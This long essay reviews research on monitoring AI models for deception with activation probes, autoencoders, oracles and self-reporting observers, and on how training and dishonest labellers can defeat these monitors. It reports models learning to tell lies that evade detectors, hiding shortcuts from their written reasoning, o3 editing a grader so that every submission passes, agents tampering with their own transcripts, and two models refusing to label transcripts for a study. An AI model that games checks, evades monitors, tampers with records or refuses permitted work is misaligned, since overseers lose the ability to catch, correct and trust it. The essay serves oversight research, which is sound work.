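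| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hidden tasks in BashArena | Messages and actions | Probe (98.0% to 97.6% on the Qwen agent), by more when false alarms must be rare |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Trained lies about a hidden goal or habit | The target's own "yes" and "no" probabilities | Neither (medians of 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for self-report) |
| EleutherAI | Contest lies, organisers' baselines | Conversation, read by a small reviewer | Reviewer (75.8% to 64.4% for the best probe) |
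| EleutherAI | Contest lies, the team's final entries | Conversation, read by a small reviewer | Reviewer with internal signals added (94.5% to 92.6% without) |
| Goodfire | Reward hacking by agents | Chain of thought | Probe caught cases that reviewers missed, by the company's account |
| Taylor, Black and colleagues | Deliberate underperformance | Outputs | Probe looked more promising, but neither was reliable |
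| AuditBench | Discovering an unknown hidden behaviour | Conversations with the target | Tools that do not read internals |

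## Whether training erodes the internal signal

A developer with a working lie probe can run it on the coding assistant and investigate the reports it flags. The developer can also use the probe in training, reducing the assistant's reward whenever the probe flags one of its reports. This might produce an assistant that doesn't lie, but it might instead produce one whose lies the probe no longer detects, leaving the developer without a working probe.

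### Two ways to lower the same score

Suppose the assistant's repair to the refund code fails a test, and the reviewer rewards reports of success. Over many attempts during training, the assistant's reports vary by chance, and some admit the failure while others falsely claim success. The probe flags most of these lies but misses a few. Training then makes well-rewarded reports more likely and penalized ones, including the flagged lies, less likely. Honest reports and missed lies both escape the penalty, but the missed lies also earn the reviewer's reward for success. Over many rounds, training can push the assistant towards whatever the missed lies have in common.

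If lies that the probe misses are rare enough, training may never reinforce them, and the assistant becomes honest because only honest reports reliably avoid the penalty. The alarms fall towards zero whether the assistant has become honest or has learned to tell lies the probe misses, so the developer needs separate evidence to tell which has happened, such as a comparison of the reports with the test results.

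Monitoring alone creates no such pressure, because a high score does not change the assistant. An intermediate option is to use the alarms to guide the choice of training method. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* predicts that much of the value of lie detection will come from this use, since developers could find a failure, correct their method and try again.

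The risk of retraining after the probe raises an alarm depends on how the developer retrains. Suppose half of all training runs produce an assistant with a hidden goal that it denies, and the probe catches 40% of such denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. If the developer repeats the same run from scratch until the probe raises no alarm, the assistant that passes has a 38% chance of having a hidden goal, the same as if the first model tested had passed. Repeating the run doesn't teach any model to hide, but it doesn't make a pass more reassuring either. If the developer instead adjusts the training method after each alarm and keeps whatever changes stop the alarms, the process starts to resemble training on the probe.

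### When training on a lie detector produced honesty

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests which outcome training produces. It considers a developer with two kinds of labeller: expensive ones, who recognise lies, and cheap ones, who prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie. The developer has expensive labellers mark 5% of the data and trains a probe on their labels. Cheap labellers mark the rest, but an expensive labeller reviews any answer the probe flags.

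The dataset contained about 65,000 artificial conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app's internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted information in the conversation.

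They simulated the labellers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. With these rewards, a labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. They then trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts the labellers' preferences, and used its scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of on its own attempts. The table shows three of the resulting models.

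| Training method | Detector's recall | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The detector's recall mattered most for reinforcement learning. Once recall dropped below about 70–75%, the share of lies jumped to more than 85%.

A simple calculation shows that these models had not just started lying at random. If the detector catches a share *r* of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

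2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*

Telling the truth always earns a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying earns a higher reward only if the detector's recall, *r*, is below one third. At a recall of 70%, it would earn −0.1. The models must therefore have learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector misses, and Cundy and Gleave found that they did evade it with very high probability.

High recall led to honesty even though an undetected lie still received the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave suggest that at high recall the labelled data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to score them highly. A stronger reward model with access to the true rewards generally led to more lying at the same recall. This makes the honest result less reassuring, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and might learn from the rare lies that go undetected. However, detectors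 also improve with the size of the model they read, and the experiments with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

The second factor was how far training allowed the model to drift from where it started. Reinforcement learning maximised

*J* = *R* − *β* · *D*_KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *R* is the reward, *π* is the model in training and *π*₀ is a fixed reference model. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and *β* sets the penalty for that difference. With a detector of about 70% recall, lying fell towards zero as *β* rose, while at values below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a recall of about 90%, *β* made much less difference. Developers may not want to use this protection, since they now train reasoning models with lower and lower values of *β*, as Cundy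 and Gleave note.

The third factor was the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers to each question and gets a score for each, so it can find out which lies succeed. DPO doesn't let the model do this, and models trained with it lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall. But reinforcement learning usually produces more capable models.

The study doesn't show whether the trained model's activations still carried a sign of its lies, because the detector always read the activations of the original model, even when it scored text that the trained model had written. The trained model could therefore lower its score only by changing its words. The study does show that training can teach a model to write lies that a fixed detector misses. Many of these lies still scored well above honest answers and only just below the alarm threshold, so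 a lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with recall above 90% on the relevant kind of material, a strong limit on drift, and a further monitor that is not used in training. Their own detector reached about 91% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on conversations much like those it had learned from. Probes for hidden goals had a median recall of only 40% in the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, so penalising an assistant with such a probe looks like a bad idea.

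### Why activations may hold up better than text

Most training does not use a probe, so developers also need to know whether ordinary training erodes the signal. Although activations can change a great deal without anyone noticing, FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that typical reinforcement learning makes it harder for a model to hide from a probe than from a reviewer that reads text.

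Their first reason is that a model needs its internal representations to do its work. An assistant that has put a backdoor in the refund code has to keep track of it, or its next edit may break the backdoor. Training could hide that information from a probe only by changing both how the network represents it and every later computation that uses it. The team say that models have difficulty learning entirely new representations this late in training, and that suppressing existing ones tends to make a model less capable.

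This reason applies only to representations that the model uses. If a probe detects a by-product of lying that affects nothing else, training could remove the by-product without impairing the model. Researchers can test whether the model uses a representation by altering the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did.

The other reason is that ordinary training puts more pressure on outputs than on internal states. A grader that reads only the assistant's report gives the same words the same reward, whatever the probe would have scored. The reward therefore doesn't favour a low probe score, although activations may still shift as a side effect of other learning. Adding the probe's score to the reward removes this protection.

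FAR.AI reports a surprising lack of optimisation against probes in its study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as software tests. But other researchers have trained models to escape probes in experiments, so the signal may not survive training.

A probe can also lose accuracy even when the model isn't trained to fool it. The "did you lie?" probe that Cooney and colleagues built did worse on models trained to keep a secret than on a model given one in its instructions. A developer who continues training the assistant should therefore measure the probe's error rate again afterwards.

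### What happens to written reasoning

The evidence about the chain of thought is more extensive and less encouraging. In 2025, OpenAI found that its reasoning models often said outright that they planned to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that another language model could flag this effectively. It also found that strong supervision of the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

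Google later did something similar by accident when, during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that wording related to shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

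If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A reviewer that relied on the reasoning text would have found fewer shortcuts at the end and missed about four times as many. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. But Google also did a comparable run with the reasoning removed from view, and the mentions stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause.

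The damage probably depends on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI has also graded chains of thought by accident, and *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. Three leading developers have made the same kind of mistake, so a rule against training on a monitor is clearly hard to follow. Probes may be somewhat safer from such accidents, because a grader normally receives text, and someone would have to deliberately connect it to the activations.

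### Keeping monitors out of the reward

OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning and is improving its internal processes to prevent further accidental grading. It kept this policy even though past accidents seemed to do little harm, because it expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) extends the concern to its monitoring of agents more generally, which uses activation probes as well as reviewers. It discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade.

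Leaving the chain of thought ungraded does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still make the reasoning look safe. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because each part of the text depends on what came before, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning too. The paper proposes remedies for both effects.

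The second mechanism might affect activations too, since the output depends on them even more directly. If an internal state tends to lead to answers that score well, rewarding those answers also reinforces the state. This weakens FAR.AI's argument about pressure, but not the argument that a model needs its representations, because an assistant that hides a backdoor still has to represent its location, whatever the grader sees.

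Written reasoning has a similar protection when a task is so hard that the model can't solve it without writing out the steps. FAR.AI mentions work in which models struggled to hide their reasoning on difficult problems. But this protection is likely to shrink. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

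Some training may reverse the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought, roughly, for how much it helps to predict the model's answer. This stage uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so the model has no detector to learn to fool. The method improved monitorability in three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide from a monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped both text monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses.

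## When another language model reads the activations

A linear probe has no aims of its own, but monitoring internal states can still involve language models in two ways. Language models often write and grade the examples used to train a probe, and some newer tools replace the probe with a language model that describes the activations in words. In either case, the developer may again depend on a model whose honesty nobody has established.

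### Who labels the examples

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, each labelled for whether its final reply contains a knowing falsehood. Language models wrote about three quarters of those replies, mostly under a hidden instruction to be honest or to lie in a particular way. Gemma 3 27B and a version altered not to refuse requests wrote 47% of all the final replies.

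Other language models then checked the labels. Four inexpensive models applied the same written definition of falsehood to more than 300,000 candidate transcripts, and the team kept a transcript only if all four agreed with its label. The team informally estimated that this cut the share of wrong labels from around 6% to less than 2%.

To measure the remaining errors, the team had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 judge random samples of the transcripts they had kept. The reported error rate of 0.74% is how often Fable's judgments differed from the labels, so it leaves out any mistake that Fable shares with the four filtering models. After a first round of checks, the team also revised the definition of falsehood for some of the data, and nine of the new rules settled ambiguous cases the way Fable had. The revision makes the labels more consistent, but it also raises agreement with Fable without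 showing that its judgments were correct.

Language models also labelled some of the test data. In the agent experiments, Claude Haiku 5.5 classified each step as serving the ordinary task or the secret one.

### What a dishonest labeller could do

Suppose one of the four filtering models works to keep backdoors undetected. It can remove any transcript by disagreeing with the label, though it can't get a false label into the data unless the other three agree. If it rejected every example of a lie about a backdoor, the probe would never learn from one. Filtering cut the data from 455,899 candidates to 208,145, so a few hundred extra rejections would be hard to notice.

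A dishonest final grader could instead approve wrong labels. An error rate of 0.74% comes to about 1,200 transcripts. That many errors would do little harm if they were scattered at random, but if they all concerned one subject, they could train the probe to classify lies about it as honest. The team partly guards against this by sampling each of the 28 families of material separately, aiming to show that at most 5% of any family's labels are wrong. However, a subject can be spread thinly across many families, and Fable grades all of them.

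Even so, a dishonest labeller has less opportunity than a dishonest reviewer. A reviewer sees the change to the refund code and can decide to approve it, while a labeller works in advance and has to guess which gap in the probe's training will be useful later. Developers can look for the gap afterwards by testing the probe on backdoors of their own. The labels can also be kept and checked again. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their dataset, so anyone can recheck it by hand or with other models.

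An honest labeller that is sometimes fooled seems a more likely danger, since it exposes the probe to the human-simulator problem.

Some labels, such as those for planted backdoors and reports of test results, don't depend on a model's judgment. Several families in the dataset start from answer keys, including those of a medical licensing exam, and another uses 612 short factual statements that a person could check. For the exam with the misleading note, the labels came from the model's own answers. Other labels are weaker. In a family of questions that models answer about themselves, the "honest" answer is whatever Gemma answered, which matched the original benchmark's expected answer only 69% of the time.

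Hollinsworth and colleagues put even the examples with answer keys through the four-model filter. A developer could skip the filter for those examples and accept a few more errors. The bigger problem is that answer keys exist for exam questions and arithmetic, but not for whether a description of a code change is false. The sleeper-agent probe needed only two training texts, which a person can easily write. But the probes that caught sabotage by agents improved as the dataset grew, and checking a dataset that large by hand would be a huge job. A developer who keeps language models out of the labelling will probably get a probe that recognises fewer kinds of lie.

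### How a natural language autoencoder works

A probe tests for one thing, which its developers have to choose beforehand. An activation reader is a language model that describes another model's activations in words or answers questions about them, so it might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents one such reader, developed at Anthropic.

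A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training tries to make the average of this error as small as possible:

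error = ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor so that its output moves closer to the original activation. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that gave the smallest reconstruction error.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares the autoencoder's average error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

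fraction explained = 1 − (error of the autoencoder / error of the average guess)

If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder has an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders the team evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbaliser needs initial training because an ordinary language model writes nonsense when given a raw activation in place of a word. The team first trained both models on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Claude a passage that broke off partway and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Claude saw only the text, so the verbaliser was first trained on Claude's guesses about what the activations contain.

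### Why a low error does not make the description true

The training objective requires only that the description contain enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The description doesn't have to be true, or even readable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify what a person will learn from the descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "backdoor" and "repair" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction error would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake every backdoor for a repair.

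The proof shows that a private code is possible, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, which should have destroyed any information hidden in the exact wording. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered descriptions. Starting from Claude's plain English probably helps keep the descriptions readable, since some early runs without this step ended in garbled text even as their scores rose.

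False details are a more common problem. The descriptions often quote sentences that are not in the text, or name the wrong king from the right dynasty. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that for the autoencoder built for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular names and 24% of claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and give more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens.

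Zhang and Turner also tested how a bad labeller could affect an autoencoder. They trained several autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the first stage. In one version, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add this sentence, then dropped it completely within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

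In another version, they told Claude to write only false statements related to the text. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the normal one's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. A dishonest labeller would therefore struggle to insert a slogan, but could fill the descriptions with relevant falsehoods that hardly affect the score. One reason may be that the false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word seems to matter most for rebuilding the activation. The normal version was poor too, and its claims became less plausible during reinforcement learning, so these percentages are weak evidence about larger autoencoders.

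The verbaliser might also deceive. It starts as a copy of the target, so it may have any hidden aim that the target has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even if the target would not, because its training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. This incentive is weak for small pieces of information. If the assistant's knowledge of the backdoor accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation, leaving it out lowers the verbaliser's score by about 0.01, and that score is already 0.2 to 0.4 short of perfect.

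### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and used other methods to check what they suggested. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue to the language. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples in the training data. This finding does not depend on trusting the verbaliser, because anyone at the company can read the faulty examples.

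The team also gave Opus a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate technique that traces how internal features influence an answer supported this account. References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The team took these references to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

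The most important use was to find out whether Opus suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. The team took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if any of the descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never voiced a suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

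Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believed it was being tested, so the team changed things that should affect that belief. When they rewrote the prompts in 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every one. It rose when they altered the activations in a direction associated with being tested. The measure therefore changed as expected, but it isn't a reliable count of how often Opus was suspicious. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, it voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions of its activations showed it.

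Another experiment bears more directly on whether a copy of a deceptive model would help conceal its deception. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this from users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an autoencoder from the same model. The autoencoder's descriptions still referred to reward model biases, and an auditing agent could use them to identify the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a fixed list of features and write no text, did not reliably help the agent.

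This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the model to conceal its aim in conversation and had given it no reason to conceal anything when describing activations. The result also depended on the layer, as the descriptions at a later layer included individual biases but not what they had in common.

### Whether a monitor can rely on the descriptions

An investigator can follow up a promising description and discard a bad one. A monitor has to decide from the description whether to raise an alarm, and in October 2026 Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions are good enough for that. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and, for each one, up to eight close variants with one or two false claims. A reviewing model then had to pick out the true statement from a description of a single activation. Because the wording alone could give the answer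 away, Denamganaï compared the reviewer's score with its score when it read a description from a different conversation:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (100% − score with the wrong description)

On Qwen2.5-7B, the reviewer scored 61.5% with the right description and 56.3% with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. On Gemma-3-12B, the gain was about 25%. When the same reviewer read the conversation itself, the gain was 92–100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, so they seem to preserve the subject but lose most of the details that separate a true account from a false one.

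That test favours the conversation, which contains all the answers. Denamganaï therefore ran a second test on something the text doesn't settle, which is whether a hint changed the target's answer or the target would have given that answer anyway. The target answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. Denamganaï labelled each answer by asking the same question without the hint, so the labels required no model's judgement.

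A linear probe on the activations could tell the two cases apart with an AUROC of 72–73% on Qwen and 76–87% on Gemma. But none of the verbaliser's 1,095 descriptions mentioned the hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

Both targets were small, and Denamganaï read the activations at only one token per prompt, so a description at another token might have mentioned the hint. The results are still a strong reason not to treat a harmless description as evidence that nothing is wrong. They don't undermine the Opus audit, in which people read many tokens and confirmed what they found. The amount of computation required is another obstacle to routine monitoring. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

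### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives an activation in its prompt and answers a question about it. A developer could ask it whether the assistant believes its own change contains a backdoor. Like a verbaliser, the oracle is usually an adapted copy of the target, but its training rewards correct answers instead of a good reconstruction. For example, researchers might give the target a secret instruction, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about the instruction.

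This training works only where researchers already know the answer. Developers have to hope that an oracle trained on secret instructions will also report secret aims truthfully. But an oracle with an aim of its own could pass its training and still lie, just as a reviewer could.

Oracles also guess. A question about a backdoor suggests a plausible answer, which the oracle can give without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A developer can test for guessing by supplying an activation from a different conversation and checking whether the answer changes.

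Denamganaï tried a released oracle for Gemma in the task with the true and false statements. The reviewer gained 19% from the oracle's answers, somewhat less than from the autoencoder's descriptions. This may understate what oracles can do, because Denamganaï gave the oracle only the general request "Describe this text." Denamganaï also cites work in which oracles recovered secrets that had been trained into a model and appeared nowhere in the conversation. Other cited work found that activation readers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. The two are hard to tell apart when the reader is a copy of the target.

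### A model that answers questions about itself

In November 2026, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* proposed training the target model to report on itself instead of using a separate reader. The method adds an *observer* role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to everything the assistant computed during the conversation, but it refers to the assistant in the third person. The assistant never sees the observer's questions or answers. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer correctly reported that no code had run.

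Training has two stages. In the first, the observer learns to predict what the assistant will do and to explain what it has done. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the questions and answers for this stage, partly from samples of the assistant's behaviour and partly from traits the researchers gave the assistant in a hidden instruction. In the second stage, the observer reasons before it answers and earns a reward for accurate predictions. If it predicts a 60% chance that the assistant will do something, and the assistant does it in 80% of samples, the penalty is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

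The table shows average results on five evaluations not used in training. They cover flattery, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims, such as claims to have run code, and answers that the model's values influenced.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 90.7% |
| The same training without a separate role | 87.7% |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 86.4% |
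| A stronger external model that reads the transcript | 82.8% |
| Activation oracle | 79.6% |
| Asking the assistant | 77.6% |

These figures are for answers without reasoning. When the observer and the external reviewer could reason first, both scored about 82%. The assistant wrote no chain of thought in these tests, so the tests do not compare the observer with a reviewer that reads one.

Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 68.4% and 64.7%, which the paper presents as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. That is plausible, but both models scored well below the external reviewer, which did not have this training, so the training may instead have made them worse at judging transcripts.

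Of these methods, the observer is the most exposed to the original worry that a reviewer may be deceptively aligned, because it is the same model as its target. Its training rewards answers that match the assistant's sampled behaviour. If a deceptively aligned assistant never plants a backdoor while it suspects that it is in training, the correct prediction is that it won't plant one, and an observer that would reveal the plan earns the same reward as one that would conceal it. The paper didn't test models with trained-in hidden goals, and it acknowledges that misalignment in the assistant could spread to the observer. It also advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade them.

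Some of the observer's answers are easy to check. If it predicts that the assistant would leave out the backdoor when told that a person will read the code, the developer can run that case many times and count how often the assistant does so. A claim about why the assistant acted that way needs the kind of outside evidence that Anthropic found for the Russian replies.

### What a simple detector gives up

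| Method | What it can report | Models the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with labels from people or answer keys | One property, in cases like its examples | None |
| Larger probe with labels from models | One property, in more varied cases | The models that wrote and checked the examples |
| Natural language autoencoder | Whatever the verbaliser puts into words | A copy of the target, and the model that wrote its first descriptions |
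| Activation oracle | An answer to any question about an activation | An adapted copy of the target |
| Introspective observer | An answer to any question about the assistant | The target itself |

Only the first method fully avoids the worry about deceptive alignment. The second mostly avoids it, because the labellers never see the case that the probe will judge. The other three bring it back, because describing a problem that nobody anticipated takes general knowledge and some choice about what to mention, the same abilities that made the reviewer hard to trust.

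A developer can use a reader without trusting it by treating its output as leads to confirm with other evidence. A dishonest reader could waste the developer's time with false leads, but they would fail the check. The reader could also omit the backdoor, and checking its statements would not reveal the omission. A linear probe might find what the reader left out, as one did with the hints, but only if the developer already suspects what to look for and has examples to train the probe on.

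## Replacing the reviewer or adding to it

The argument for internal monitoring is that developers should read a target's activations instead of asking another language model to review its work. OpenAI does both with its own models. On 29 October 2026, it described the four automated layers of the system that monitors its internal agents. The first layer consists of activation probes, which read an agent's activations at every token it generates. The other three are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat it.

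By early 2026, Anthropic and Google had developed similar arrangements, but to catch users who want harmful help. In Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a language model trained as a classifier. This takes about a fortieth of the computation that the classifier alone would need. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, and testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards on every subject) in 1,700 hours of attacks. In Google's version, Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide most cases and sent the other 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash did when it judged every case.

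Both systems show that developers can run probes on real traffic at low cost. But the systems are weak evidence about deceptive models, because the adversary in both is the user rather than the model. A model that recognizes a disguised request for help with a cyberattack has no reason to hide this from a probe. Even in this easier setting, known attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tried.

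### Why the probe comes first

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them bad, and a probe catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The probe would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be true, so the person may well stop checking them carefully.

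A reviewer can sort these alarms first. The table assumes that the reviewer has the same error rates as the probe and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Actions the reviewer reads | Bad actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Reviewer alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Reviewer checks the probe's alarms | 10,089 | 81 | 100 |
| Both check everything, and either can raise an alarm | 1,000,000 | 99 | 19,898 |

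If the reviewer checks only the actions the probe flags, it reads just 1% of all actions, and people get 181 alarms, nearly half of them true. But the two together catch fewer bad actions than either would alone, because both have to flag an action before a person sees it. The developer can recover most of this loss by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe then catches 98% of bad actions and flags 5% of good ones, the reviewer reads about 50,000 actions, and people get 88 true alarms and 500 false ones.

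Real systems will do somewhat worse than the table shows, because the errors are not fully independent. Anthropic found that the errors of its probe and its classifier were only somewhat uncorrelated. For example, both may flag an honest agent that has to change a firewall.

The reviewer never sees the 10 bad actions that the probe misses. The developer could also send it a random 5% of the unflagged actions, but the reviewer would then have to read about 49,500 more actions and would catch, on average, less than one of the ten. The sample is more useful as a check on the probe. If further training of the target made the probe miss every bad action, the sample would contain about five of them, and the reviewer would probably catch four or five. The developer would then know that something was wrong with the probe, which it could not learn from the probe's failure to flag those actions.

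### What a reviewer adds

A lie probe can indicate that the coding assistant's description of its refund change looks dishonest, but not which line the developer should inspect. A reviewer can point to the three files that make up the backdoor and explain how they work together, and a person can check that explanation against the code. The reviewer can also compare the change with the user's request and the shop's list of approved emergency routes.

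A reviewer also covers more kinds of problem than a lie probe. AISI says a monitor may need to detect mistakes as well as deliberate misconduct, and a lie probe misses honest mistakes. The developer can often make a reviewer look for a new problem just by changing its instructions, while a probe would need new labelled examples.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran an earlier METR study with newer models, testing reviewers on long agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the reviewers caught this, but o3 had written the plan in its chain of thought.

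Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where a developer has to catch nearly every case. Two of the models they wanted to test, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson could probably have avoided the refusals by changing the prompt, but they kept it close to METR's so that the results would be comparable.

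### What a probe adds

The clearest advantage of a probe is its lower cost. Goodfire cites an investigation of cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic involving 481 million transcripts, and argues that using a language model to judge outputs at that scale is slow and prohibitively expensive. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. METR used language models for much of the reading and spent about $400,000 on them, according to Hall and Thompson.

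That investigation also shows why it matters that a probe has no aims. To investigate OpenAI's misbehaving agents, METR had to rely partly on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warned that this model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It also said that its analysis was "not robust to the possibility" that the models doing the reading were deceptive, which is the problem this argument starts from.

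The agents had also researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found successful but small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of activations or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. By the time METR's investigators arrived, they could not run the main model involved. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had tried to read its internal states.

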